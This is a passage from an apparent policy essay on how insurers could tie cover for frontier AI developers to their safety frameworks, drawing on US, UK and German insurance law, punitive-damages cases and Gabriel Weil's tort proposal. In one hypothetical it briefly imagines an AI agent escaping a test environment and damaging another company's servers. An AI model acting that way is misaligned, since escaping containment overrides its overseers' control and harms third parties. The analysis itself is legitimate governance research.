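Dangerous capabilities are much harder to measure. Anthropic says its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a lengthy laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

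Tying cover to test results also creates a bad incentive, because a developer can make a model look safer by testing it less thoroughly. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its earlier evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. But an insurer that rewarded low scores would encourage such omissions, so it would have to set the test method itself or send its own testers.

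The table shows the result of applying the four benchmarks to the three revisions, assuming that OpenAI has used its clause, met its own conditions and loosened some safeguards.

| Benchmark | Anthropic drops its general pledge to pause | OpenAI loosens safeguards after a rival's release | Anthropic replaces fixed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening text | Breach once Anthropic does what the old text prohibited | No breach, because the text allows it | Breach if Anthropic skips a test the old text required |
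| Amended text | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Outside standard | Probably no breach | Breach only if safeguards fall below the standard | No breach unless the standard requires the old test |
| Measured practice | No breach until practice gets worse | Breach if safeguards perform measurably worse | No breach if the new tests are at least as good |

Measured practice gives the most sensible answers in the table, but is also the most expensive benchmark to apply and the easiest to dispute. An insurer would probably do best to fix a short list of important promises for the whole policy year, let the developer amend the rest, and use inspections to check both.

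### What the law makes visible

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish any material changes and the reasons for them. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

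The published reasons may show an insurer whether the developer was responding to better science or to a competitor. But the framework that satisfies the law may not be the one an insurer has in mind. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it meets its obligations under these laws through other public documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, one critic, Nathan Calvin, calls the Frontier Compliance Framework weaker and says it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

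An adherence condition has to name the specific document the developer must follow. If it refers only to "the insured's published safety framework", the parties could argue after an accident about which document they meant. If it refers to the framework that the law requires, the insurer benefits from the developer's legal duty to follow it, but may have no remedy when the developer weakens its voluntary policy.

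Developers also disclose some changes voluntarily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how its policy changed since the previous report. An insurer could require every client to supply a similar list.

### Who would decide

If the insurer decided whether a revision weakened the framework, it would be tempted to overlook a doubtful change while the client was paying premiums and to call the same change serious after an expensive accident.

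An auditor would be more independent, but the parties would have to ask it whether a revision had weakened the framework. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its adherence to its safety policy about once a year. Under version 3.0, that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could find that Anthropic had followed version 3.0 perfectly without considering whether version 2.2 was safer.

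Even a well-informed reviewer may disagree with the developer about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR had extensive access to private data when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. If insurance cover had depended on the date of crossing, the insurer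 and the developer could each have found credible evidence for a different date.

An arbitrator could settle such a dispute, but usually only after it had arisen, and would probably need technical advice. It would be better to decide the question before a revision takes effect. The developer could send the proposed text to a reviewer whom both sides had chosen when they signed the insurance policy, and the reviewer could have 30 days to say whether it materially increased the insured risk. Anthropic already asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days, so the timetable is plausible. An arbitrator would then hear only appeals. Urgent security fixes would need an exception so that the developer could make them without waiting for the review.

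### Strict clauses and useful revisions

A strict clause could discourage developers from admitting mistakes as well as from improving their frameworks. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy, it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had also replaced some placeholder tests with ones it thought better, although the old policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. The company judged that none of the lapses it found posed more than minimal risk. Under an old-style warranty, either the delay or the replaced tests could have ended its cover, and the insurer could have used the company's own report as evidence.

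A clause that treated every deletion as a weakening would also be flawed. In October 2026, Anthropic removed a goal from its published safety plans because it had achieved it early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of outsiders paid to look for them. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as part of a general tightening of its safety practices, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. An insurer should not want to make that rewrite more expensive.

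The clause could instead borrow New York's materiality test and the term in Cottage Health's policy that allowed equally effective replacements. For most revisions, the insurer could reprice the policy and keep cover in place, suspending it only for a few serious acts, such as releasing a model without any of the promised tests. This would leave more room for dispute than a strict warranty, but a developer could adopt a better test without losing its insurance.

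It is difficult to tell from public documents whether any insurer has tied cover to a developer's own safety framework, because insurers generally do not publish the wording they agree with clients. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat, relying largely on insurers' public descriptions. It recorded which threats insurers said they covered or excluded, so it does not show what clients had to promise in return. Such a promise would be difficult for any client because, as the policyholders' lawyer interviewed by Help Net Security points out, a risk manager can more easily confirm that a company policy exists than that everyone follows it.

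## Misstated safety practices: disclosure, change of risk and rescission

Columbia Casualty sought to rescind Cottage Health's policy, which meant asking the court to undo the contract as if it had never existed. English law calls this avoidance. Rescission depends on what the insured told the insurer before the policy began, whereas most safety warranties concern what the insured does afterwards.

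English law gives an insurer strong rights over what a frontier developer says when it applies for insurance and when it renews, but very few over changes during the policy year.

### False statements in New York

Section 3105 of New York's Insurance Law (New York State Senate, *Representations by the insured*, 2014) defines a representation as a statement of past or present fact that an applicant makes to induce the insurer to grant cover. A developer that writes "we tested our current model for hacking ability in March" has made a representation. If it writes "we will test our next model", it has made a promise about the future, and the insurer would need a warranty or condition to enforce it.

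A false representation defeats cover only if it was material, meaning the insurer would have refused "to make such contract" had it known the truth. The insurer can prove this by showing how it treats similar applicants. Insurance Journal's *New York Insured's Lies About Pool Voided Coverage for Apartment Building Fire* (2022) describes a landlord who had not disclosed a swimming pool. After a fire, the insurer produced underwriting guidelines that listed pools as an unacceptable risk, and the court found the misstatement material. An insurer of AI developers has few past applicants to use as evidence, so it should write down in advance which missing tests would lead it to reject a developer.

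According to Barclay Damon's *Policy Void for Innocent Material Misrepresentation in Application* (2008), New York courts have long held that even an innocent misstatement voids the policy if it is material, although some decisions have arguably departed from the rule. A developer could therefore lose all its cover because a risk manager told the insurer, sincerely but wrongly, that another team had run the tests.

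The insurer may also have to show reliance, meaning that it acted on the false statement. The materiality test partly covers this, since it depends on what this particular insurer would have done. But the law firm MSEK points out that section 3105 does not directly address whether an insurer alleging fraud must also prove the elements of fraud in judge-made law. An insurer whose own inspectors had already found that the tests had lapsed would struggle to show that the developer's denial misled it.

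The section is also unclear about price. Suppose the insurer charged a premium of $18 million but would have charged $30 million if it had known the truth. The insurer could argue that it owes nothing because a policy priced at $30 million is not "such contract" as the one it sold. The developer would reply that the insurer owes the whole claim because it would still have offered cover. The section does not provide for partial payment.

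### Travelers v International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in early 2022. It disclosed that hackers had entered its systems in December 2020 using an administrator's username and password, and said it had since improved its security. It also stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, for administrative or privileged access. The $1 million policy began on 4 April, according to Reed Smith (2022), and ICS suffered a ransomware attack in May.

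Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS had used multi-factor authentication to protect only its firewall, not its server. In July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* explains that under Illinois law, an insurer can void a policy if the applicant gave a false answer intending to deceive, or if the false answer materially affected either the insurer's decision to accept the risk or the hazard it took on.

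The case ended within two months. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that on 26 August the two companies jointly asked the court to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception". They agreed that it would cover no past, present or future claims, that the dismissal would be final, and that each side would pay its own costs.

Because ICS consented, no judge had to decide whether its answer was false or material. ICS may have thought it could not defend the answer, or that a $1 million policy was not worth a long lawsuit. AI developers can learn more from the order of events than from the outcome. Travelers accepted a signed statement in spring and discovered the alleged gap only after an attack. Dark Reading's *Cyber insurers clamp down on clients self attestation of security controls* suggested that the case could change how underwriters treat such statements. An insurer that relied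 on a developer's own account of its safety tests would probably also discover a problem only after a large claim.

### Fair presentation in the United Kingdom

Under section 3 of the *Insurance Act 2015*, a business must make a "fair presentation of the risk" before it buys cover. It must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough that a prudent insurer would know to ask more questions. Its statements of fact must be substantially correct, and it must make statements of expectation or belief in good faith.

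Under British law, a circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision to take the risk or the terms it would offer. This test is wider than New York's because it includes facts that would only have raised the price. The British duty can also be breached by silence, whereas section 3105 deals with false statements. A developer that had privately decided to abandon its hacking tests would probably have to tell the insurer even if the application form did not ask.

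Under the Act, a company is treated as knowing what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know, as well as anything they suspected but deliberately avoided confirming. The company also ought to know whatever a reasonable search would have revealed, including information held by staff outside senior management. A developer therefore could not safely fill in the application without involving its evaluation team.

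The insurer has a remedy only if it shows that a fair presentation would have led it to refuse cover or to offer different terms. Schedule 1 to the Act, *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, then grades the remedy:

- If the breach was deliberate or reckless, which the insurer must prove, it may avoid the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premium.
- If the breach was neither deliberate nor reckless but the insurer would have refused cover altogether, it may avoid the policy and refuse all claims, but must return the premium.
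- If the insurer would have used different terms, it may apply those terms as if they had been in the policy from the start.
- If it would have charged more, it may reduce each claim in proportion to the missing premium.

The formula for the reduction is

*share of the claim paid = premium charged ÷ premium the insurer would have charged*

With $18 million charged and $30 million due, the share is 18 ÷ 30, or 60 percent. On a $200 million claim within the policy limit, the insurer pays $120 million and the developer bears $80 million. The reduction applies to what the insurer would otherwise owe, so on a $400 million award under a policy with a $250 million limit, the insurer pays 60 percent of $250 million, or $150 million.

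An insurer may use the last two remedies together. If it would have charged $30 million and excluded harm from untested models, it owes 60 percent of other losses but nothing for a loss that an untested model caused.

Businesses can negotiate a milder result. Airmic, a British association for risk managers, drafted a sample clause that lets the insured pay the missing premium instead of accepting a smaller claim payment. In the example, the developer would pay $12 million and recover the full $200 million. This is reasonable for an innocent mistake, but it weakens the incentive to search carefully beforehand. If the insurer checks answers only after large claims, a careless developer pays the full premium only in years when it makes a large claim.

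### Governance documents as statements

A developer may tell its insurer far more in supporting documents than on the application form, for example in evaluation results and model cards. These documents can matter even if the policy does not incorporate them. Commercial Division Blog's *Claim for Material Misrepresentation in the Inducement of an Insurance Contract* reports that in *CIFG v J.P. Morgan* (2016), a New York appeals court held that a claim under section 3105 need not rest on a written application. A false statement in a slide presentation to underwriters could be enough.

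In his 2026 interview with Help Net Security, David Halbreich, a partner at Reed Smith, suggested other protections besides the limits on intent and materiality described earlier. The policy could say that a misstatement affects the company's cover only if certain named people knew of it, and that misstatements in the application are not grounds for rescinding the whole policy. A risk manager could also limit any statement to what he or she personally knows.

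This advice serves Halbreich's clients, the policyholders. An insurer trying to enforce a safety framework would want nearly the opposite. For example, if only three executives' knowledge counts, the developer keeps its cover when an evaluation team hides a skipped test from those executives. The insurer could still accept a limit on rescission if it kept the right to reduce claim payments, since it mainly wants to avoid covering a large risk for the premium of a small one.

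### Changes during the policy

Under English law, the insurer generally bears any increase in risk after the policy begins. Smith, in *The effect of subsequent increases of risk on contracts of insurance*, calls this rule well established and argues that an insurer can avoid it only through the wording of the contract. The rule exists because the insurer assessed the risk at the start and should have priced in the possibility that it would grow. The rule does not apply if the thing insured has been replaced by something else, since the insurer never agreed to cover the replacement.

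Insurers therefore write increase-of-hazard clauses, which require the insured to report any increase in risk, or suspend or end cover when the risk increases. The In-House Lawyer's *Insureds’ continuing obligations through the policy period* describes how English courts have treated these clauses. In *Kausar v Eagle Star* (2000), a clause required notice of any change that increased the risk and withdrew cover until the insurer had accepted the change in writing. The Court of Appeal refused to read it literally, because a hurricane forecast would then have ended the cover.

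A clause tied to particular facts is more effective. In *Ansari v New India Assurance*, a landlord had told his insurer that an automatic sprinkler system protected his building. The policy would end if the facts stated in the proposal form (the application) changed materially. Someone turned the sprinklers off, and the building later burned. The trial judge distinguished *Kausar* because this clause concerned the facts in the proposal rather than increased risk in general, as Insure Reinsure explains. There was also evidence that the landlord knew the system was not working. The appeal court agreed that turning off the system indefinitely had ended the cover, according to Pinsent Masons' *Ansari v New India Assurance Limited*.

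An AI insurer could follow *Ansari* by requiring the developer to state in its application which tests it runs and which safeguards it operates, and making cover depend on those facts staying materially the same. But automatic termination would be too harsh for many changes. The In-House Lawyer recommends a clause that names the relevant changes, such as material amendments to controls declared to the insurer. Under this clause, the insurer must explain how the risk has changed and propose new terms for the rest of the policy. The insured can reject them and leave with a refund of the unused premium, and the original cover continues until it leaves. This would suit a revised safety framework well, because the developer would learn the price of the change without immediately losing its insurance.

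CMS's *Insurance law and regulation in Germany* explains that German statute requires a policyholder who becomes aware of an increased risk to notify the insurer without undue delay. If the policyholder doesn't, the insurer may cancel the policy, charge more or exclude the added risk. The insurer has one month from learning of the increase to choose, and it loses these rights if the risk returns to its original level. The policyholder also may not increase the risk without the insurer's consent, according to a 2014 German court decision reproduced by Omnilex (2014).

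A German insurer may refuse to pay for a later loss if the policyholder intentionally increased the risk. If the policyholder was grossly negligent, the insurer may reduce the payment according to the degree of fault. In both cases the increased risk must have caused the loss or made it larger. The insurer must still pay if it had a month to cancel and let that month pass without cancelling. The Act has a separate section on "jumbo risks", according to Gesetze im Internet, the German government's statute site, so a large developer and its insurer may have more freedom to write their own rules.

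### Renewal

English law treats a renewal as a new contract, so the duty of fair presentation applies again, according to the explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*. A developer that had no duty to mention a dropped test in February must disclose it before renewing the following January, if it is material and the insurer does not already know. A limited form of the duty also applies when the parties vary a policy during the year, so a developer that asked for a higher limit in June would have to disclose changes in the risk relevant to that request.

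A false statement at renewal can be especially costly under claims-made cover. If the insurer avoids the 2028 policy because of such a statement, the developer may lose cover for a 2028 lawsuit over a model it released in 2027, even though everything it told the insurer in 2027 was true.

Insurers can also lose their rights at this stage. In *Scottish Coal v Royal and Sun Alliance* (2008), insurers who extended a mine's policy by one month waived their right to avoid it for non-disclosure, according to Pinsent Masons' *The Scottish Coal Company Limited v Royal and Sun Alliance Insurance PLC*. An insurer that discovers just before renewal that a developer's tests are missing should reserve its rights before agreeing to any extension.

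### A framework that staff did not follow

Suppose a developer gives its insurer its published safety framework in January and says that it tests every new model for hacking ability before release, but staff skipped the tests for two of its last five models. In July, criminals use one of the untested models to break into a hospital, and the insurer discovers that the tests were skipped.

Under New York law, the developer has misstated its present practice, and the insurer can rescind the policy if it would have refused cover had it known the truth, whether or not the developer's executives believed the statement. In the United Kingdom, if the executives knew that staff were skipping tests, the insurer could probably show a deliberate or reckless breach and refuse all claims. If only a few engineers knew, and a reasonable search would have revealed the problem, the insurer would more likely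 be limited to the milder remedies. For example, it would pay 60 percent of each claim if it would have written the same policy but charged $30 million instead of $18 million.

If the developer had handed over the framework without saying anything about compliance, the New York insurer would have a weaker case, because the document is genuine. The insurer could still argue that the developer implied that staff followed the framework by supplying it. *Ansari* offers some support by analogy, since the English court took "protected by sprinklers" to mean that the sprinklers worked. In the United Kingdom, failing to disclose the skipped tests would itself be a breach. In Germany, according to CMS, the developer would have had to disclose them only if the insurer had asked in writing.

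### A framework weakened a month later

In a second case, the developer follows its safety framework until the insurance policy begins on 1 January. In February it publishes a weaker framework that no longer requires hacking tests, and in May it releases an untested model that causes a large loss.

The insurer has no false statement to rely on, because the January application was true. If executives had already decided in December to drop the tests, a British insurer could argue that they had concealed a material circumstance, but a New York insurer would need to find a false statement by the developer about its current plans.

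Without a clause on changed risk, an English insurer would have to pay the May loss in full, even if it had read about the new framework in February. With a clause like the one in *Ansari*, cover could end when the developer stopped testing, provided the application had described the tests. Publishing the new framework might not end cover by itself, because the change must have a significant bearing on the risk, and the risk would hardly have changed if the developer had kept running its old tests.

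Under the German rules, the developer would have to notify the insurer, which could then reprice the policy. If the insurer did nothing, it might find it hard to deny that its one-month period to respond had begun in February, because the change was public. It would then have to pay the May loss. Insurers therefore have a reason to read revised frameworks promptly.

Rescission is therefore much better suited to hidden non-compliance than to the open weakening of a safety framework. An insurer that wants to discourage open weakening has to write its own clause if the country has no rule like Germany's.

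### Candour or vague answers

The case for rescission is that it makes lying expensive. Rivkin Radler's *Recissions Based on ‘Material Misrepresentations’ Can Help Combat Fraud* takes this view in its title. The premium example shows why a milder remedy may be too weak. Assume the fair premium is $30 million, equal to the insurer's expected claims. A developer that lies pays $18 million and saves $12 million. Let *q* be the share of claims, by value, for which the insurer discovers the lie.

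If discovery only reduces the payment to 60 percent, the developer's expected loss from lying is $12 million (40 percent of $30 million) multiplied by *q*, so lying is profitable whenever *q* is below 1. If discovery lets the insurer refuse the claim and keep the premium, the expected loss is $30 million multiplied by *q*, so lying is profitable only when *q* is below 0.4. Insurers have strong reasons to investigate large claims, so *q* may well be above 0.4. A developer that particularly fears a ruinous loss would be even more cautious.

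But the threat of rescission also gives an honest developer a reason to say less. Halbreich advises companies to revise statements that are too broad for one person to confirm. This is sensible for the client, but the insurer may then learn only that a framework exists, which it could have read online. A developer might also keep fewer records of failed or late tests, because those records would help the insurer rescind the policy. Keeping fewer records would make the developer less safe and harder to insure.

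British law limits this problem. According to the explanatory notes, neither a "data dump" nor an overly brief or cryptic presentation is likely to be good enough, and executives gain nothing by deliberately avoiding a question whose answer they suspect. New York's section 3105 gives insurers less protection when an applicant carefully stays silent, so an insurer there has to ask precise questions. It could ask for the dates and results of the hacking tests on each model released in the past year, rather than "Do you test your models?", which invites a vague answer.

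Nobody appears to have measured whether rescission makes applicants more candid or more evasive. It probably does some of both, depending on how harshly the law treats honest errors. For a developer with many teams and fast-changing tests, the British approach seems better than New York's. It lets insurers refuse all claims after a deliberate or reckless breach but provides milder remedies for most others. An insurer could improve on this approach by checking the important records before it sells the policy. The Act already lets applicants correct a statement before the contract begins, and the policy could extend that right, so that a developer that found and reported a skipped test during the policy term would keep its cover but pay a higher premium from then on.

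## Deliberate misconduct and punitive damages

A developer that told its insurer the truth and broke no policy condition can still lose cover if it meant to cause the harm, because liability insurance is for accidents. An insurer sets its premium by estimating how often losses will occur, which it cannot do for losses that the insured can cause at will. Covering intended harm would also let someone injure another person and leave other policyholders to pay.

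General liability policies therefore contain an expected-or-intended exclusion. A typical version, from the policy in the California Supreme Court case *J. C. Penney Casualty Ins. Co. v. M. K.* (1991), excluded injury "either expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". Under this wording, the exclusion depends on what the insured thought about the injury rather than on whether the insured acted on purpose.

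### Negligence, recklessness and intent

California applies a similar rule even to policies that lack the exclusion. Under section 533 of its Insurance Code, an insurer is not liable for a loss caused by the insured's "wilful act", but the insured's negligence does not release the insurer from liability (FindLaw, *California Code, Insurance Code*).

People are negligent when they fail to take reasonable care, whether or not they notice the danger. They are reckless when they know of a serious risk and take it anyway. They intend harm when they want it to happen. Courts often treat people the same way if they knew that harm was practically certain.

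In *J. C. Penney*, the court acknowledged that section 533 contradicts itself if read literally, because negligent people often act wilfully. A driver may speed on purpose, for example, and still crash by accident. The court concluded that section 533 leaves both negligent and reckless acts insurable. The defendant, who had sexually abused a child, claimed that he meant her no harm, but the court ruled against him because it considered the abuse itself to be the harm.

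### A safeguard dropped to ship sooner

Suppose a developer's board votes to remove a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking, because keeping it would delay a release by two months. The directors know that criminals might misuse the model, but they think this is unlikely and expect no harm. Criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital's systems, injuring patients.

The expected-or-intended exclusion should not apply, because the board neither wanted nor expected the injuries. Section 533 should not apply either, because the board was reckless at worst. Deliberately changing a policy is different from deliberately injuring someone, just as speeding is different from running someone over on purpose. Much corporate negligence consists of deliberate decisions about budgets, staffing and deadlines, and liability insurance would be of little use to companies if it excluded the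 harm from all such decisions.

The answer could change if the directors knew more. In *Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's*, the California Court of Appeal considered whether insurers had to cover ConAgra's payment into a $1.15 billion fund for removing lead paint from homes. ConAgra, a food company, had to contribute as the successor to W.P. Fuller, a paint manufacturer that had promoted lead paint for indoor use. ConAgra argued that section 533 applied only if Fuller had been substantially certain that its few promotions would lead to widespread deteriorating paint. According to Duane Morris' *Lead Paint Coverage Claim Bites the Dust* (2022), the court rejected this argument and found Fuller's "actual knowledge" of the hazard sufficient. Claims Journal's *Calif. Law Bars Coverage for Lead Paint Damages, Appellate Court Rules* (2022) reported that the insurers did not have to cover the payment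 of about $101.7 million.

A developer would be in a similar position if its own records showed that models without the filter were already injuring people. A staff memo that put the chance of serious misuse at 2 percent should be less damaging, because it describes a risk rather than a known harm. But *Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's* gives insurers a reason to search such memos for stronger evidence of what the developer knew.

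A recent ruling against Meta is more worrying for developers. Thousands of lawsuits allege that the company's social media platforms harmed young users. In February 2026 a Delaware judge, applying California law, held that Meta's insurers did not have to pay for its defence. The judge reasoned that the intentional design of a platform is not an accident, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026) explains. Meta had argued that it never intended to cause addiction or depression, but the insurers replied that it only had to intend the conduct that led to them, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026). Law360's *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* adds that the judge treated "voluntary business decisions" as deliberate even where the lawsuits alleged negligence.

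On that reasoning, the board's vote could leave the developer without general liability cover even though the directors expected no harm. The developer could argue that the criminals' attack was an independent event that it did not foresee, but it had built the filter because it foresaw such attacks.

Other courts may not follow the ruling. JD Supra's *New Decisions Question the Boundaries* calls California an outlier, since most courts treat an injury as accidental if the insured did not expect or intend it. Meta can also appeal, as Mondaq's *Insurance Coverage For Emerging AI And Social Media Liabilities* points out. Mondaq also notes that technology errors and omissions policies, which a developer might turn to instead, often exclude bodily injury. Both kinds of policy could therefore fail to cover the patients' claims.

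### Punitive damages and the split among the states

Courts award compensatory damages to make up for a victim's loss. In serious cases they may add punitive damages to punish the wrongdoer and deter others. To win punitive damages in California, the victim must prove that the defendant intended injury or acted despicably with a "conscious disregard" for others' rights or safety. A reckless board could therefore have insurance for the compensatory part of an award and still face a dispute over coverage for the punitive part.

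A federal appeals court set out the main argument against insuring punitive damages in *Northwestern National Casualty Company v. McNulty* (1962). A drunk driver going at least 80 miles an hour had crashed into Edward McNulty's car and left him with permanent brain damage. The jury awarded McNulty $37,500 in compensation and $20,000 in punitive damages. The court reasoned that insurance serves the purpose of compensation, which is to spare an innocent person the loss, but defeats the purpose of punishment, because someone else pays. It accepted an exception for employers who are liable only because of what an employee did. A developer might therefore be able to insure against punitive damages for an engineer's unauthorised act, but not for conduct its board approved.

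The California Supreme Court took the same side in *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Transamerica Ins. Co.* (1999). Solaglas, PPG's predecessor, had routinely fitted windscreens with silicone although industry safety standards required urethane. When a truck crashed, its windscreen came out, and the driver was thrown through the opening and paralysed. A Colorado jury awarded him $5.1 million in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages. The case resembles the AI example because Solaglas had chosen a weaker safety practice but, as far as the judgment shows, did not want to hurt anyone.

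Solaglas's insurer had turned down a chance to settle within the policy limits, so PPG argued that the insurer should reimburse the $1 million. The court refused by four votes to three. The majority thought the insurer would pass the cost on to the public, which would defeat the purpose of the punishment. Justice Mosk noted in dissent that an insurer may offer money in a settlement to avoid punitive damages as well as compensatory ones. Even in California, then, an insurer can pay to remove the threat of punitive damages by settling before a verdict.

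Delaware allows insurance for punitive damages. In *Whalen v. On-Deck, Inc.* (1986), a weighted ring designed for baseball bats flew off a softball bat and hit a man in the face. He won $60,000 in punitive damages from the manufacturer, which he said had known of the danger and given no warning. The Delaware Supreme Court found no public policy against insuring such an award and did not want to override a contract without one. It added that higher premiums or the loss of insurance could still punish the company. By the plaintiff's count, 25 jurisdictions then permitted such insurance and 13 states prohibited it. New York and Colorado prohibit it, as California does.

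The table applies these rules to the board's vote, assuming that the policy has the usual exclusion and otherwise covers both kinds of damages.

| What the directors knew | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages, California law | Punitive damages, Delaware law |
|---|---|---|---|
| They overlooked a risk they should have noticed | Insurer pays | Normally none | Normally none |
| They knew of a serious risk and took it | Insurer pays, unless the court follows the Meta ruling | Developer pays | Insurer pays |
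| They knew harm was practically certain | Developer pays | Developer pays | Developer pays |

### Choosing a favourable law

A company can try to avoid a state's ban on insuring punitive damages by choosing a policy governed by the law of a state that permits it. Some policies go further with a "most favourable jurisdiction" clause, which applies the law of any state connected to the claim that would allow payment. A court in a state with a ban might refuse to enforce either clause.

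Without a clause choosing which state's law governs the policy, it is hard to predict which law a court will apply. Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds D&O Coverage Applies To Fraudulent Conduct* reports that in a 2021 case about directors' and officers' insurance, the court applied Delaware law because the food company Dole was incorporated there, although its headquarters were in California. Meta is also incorporated in Delaware, but the judge in its case applied California law to its general liability policies. A developer therefore cannot count on Delaware's rules just because it is incorporated there.

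Large companies can also buy a separate policy, known as a punitive wrap, from an insurer in a place such as Bermuda. It pays punitive damages that the American insurer would have covered if local law allowed it. These policies usually require disputes to be arbitrated abroad, so an American judge may never decide whether the coverage is lawful. A state that wanted AI developers to bear punitive damages themselves would have to address these policies as well.

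### Regulatory fines

Fines are harder to insure. According to the *McNulty* court, nobody disputed that insurance against criminal fines would be void. Section 533.5 of the *California Insurance Code* also prohibits cover for fines, penalties and restitution in criminal cases, and in unfair competition and false advertising cases brought by public prosecutors. Whether other civil penalties can be insured depends on the state and the policy.

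Coverage can also depend on whether a payment is classified as a penalty or as damages. In 2015 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a policy's exclusion for "penalties" did not apply to damages imposed under a Louisiana statute, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Rules That Statutory Damages Are Not Excluded "Penalties"* (2015). If an AI safety law provided for both fines and damages to victims, a developer would probably find the damages easier to insure.

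### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil wants courts to use punitive damages to make AI developers pay for the risk of catastrophes that are too large to compensate. He calls these risks uninsurable, meaning that they exceed what insurers could pay, not that the law forbids the cover. He sets out the argument in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* and in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024):

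1. Advanced AI puts people at risk who are not party to any sale. Developers will take more care if they have to pay for the harm they cause.
2. Most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes after which nobody could collect damages, because humanity is extinct, the courts have stopped working, or the award exceeds the developer's assets and insurance. Weil put the ceiling for insurance at around $10 billion.
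3. Beyond the point of bankruptcy, a developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm might be.
4. Some smaller accidents reveal that a developer was running a much larger risk. An AI agent might escape a test environment, for instance, and damage another company's servers.
5. After such a near miss, the court can charge the developer for the catastrophe that might have happened, based on how likely the developer should have thought it when it released the model.
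6. A developer that expects such awards will take as much care as if it had to pay for the catastrophe itself.

In a simplified version with one possible near miss, the award would be

*punitive damages = pH ÷ r*

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *H* is the harm it would do, and *r* is the probability of the near miss. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million. With a 10 percent chance of a near miss, the award would be $1 billion. The developer's expected payment is then 10 percent of $1 billion, which equals the expected harm.

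Premise 4 is the most doubtful. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. Developers might also work to prevent near misses without reducing the danger behind them. In response, he proposes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* giving heavy weight to whether preventing the smaller accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. That would help, but a jury would have to judge how two rare events are related.

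The awards could also be too large to collect. In the interview, Weil imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that comes to 8,100 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, a figure the interviewer attributes to US regulators, the expected harm is $81 billion. Courts tend to put a somewhat lower value on a life, but many developers could not pay even a fraction of that, so the original problem would return.

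Existing law is another obstacle. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that the US Constitution limits their size relative to compensatory damages. A legislature could relax the malice or recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit. He is less concerned that juries would miscalculate damages, since developers would still face roughly the right incentive if juries erred in both directions.

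### If insurers could pay the award

Insurance need not defeat Weil's purpose. In the $1 billion example, the fair premium for covering the award is $100 million. A safeguard that halves the chance of catastrophe, while leaving the chance of a near miss unchanged, halves the award and cuts the fair premium to $50 million. The developer saves as much on average as it would if it paid the award itself.

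For a developer with few assets, insurance may even strengthen the incentive. If it has only $300 million and no insurance, its expected loss is 10 percent of that, or $30 million. The safeguard would reduce the award to $500 million, still more than the developer could pay, so its expected loss would stay at $30 million. With full insurance, the same safeguard saves it $50 million. Like the judgment-proof party in Shavell's example, such a developer would not buy the cover unless the law required it. Weil favours insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice of one of his talks.

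Where a state bans insurance for punitive damages, an insurer has no reason to price or monitor the risk of an award it can't lawfully pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) similarly argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that premiums will not track risks for which developers are not liable. A state that adopted Weil's proposal and wanted insurers to help enforce it would therefore need to permit insurance for punitive damages. It could do so without rejecting *McNulty*, because that court said the public policy question depends on what the damages are for. The damages Weil proposes would mainly put a price on risk, whereas the *McNulty* award was meant to punish.

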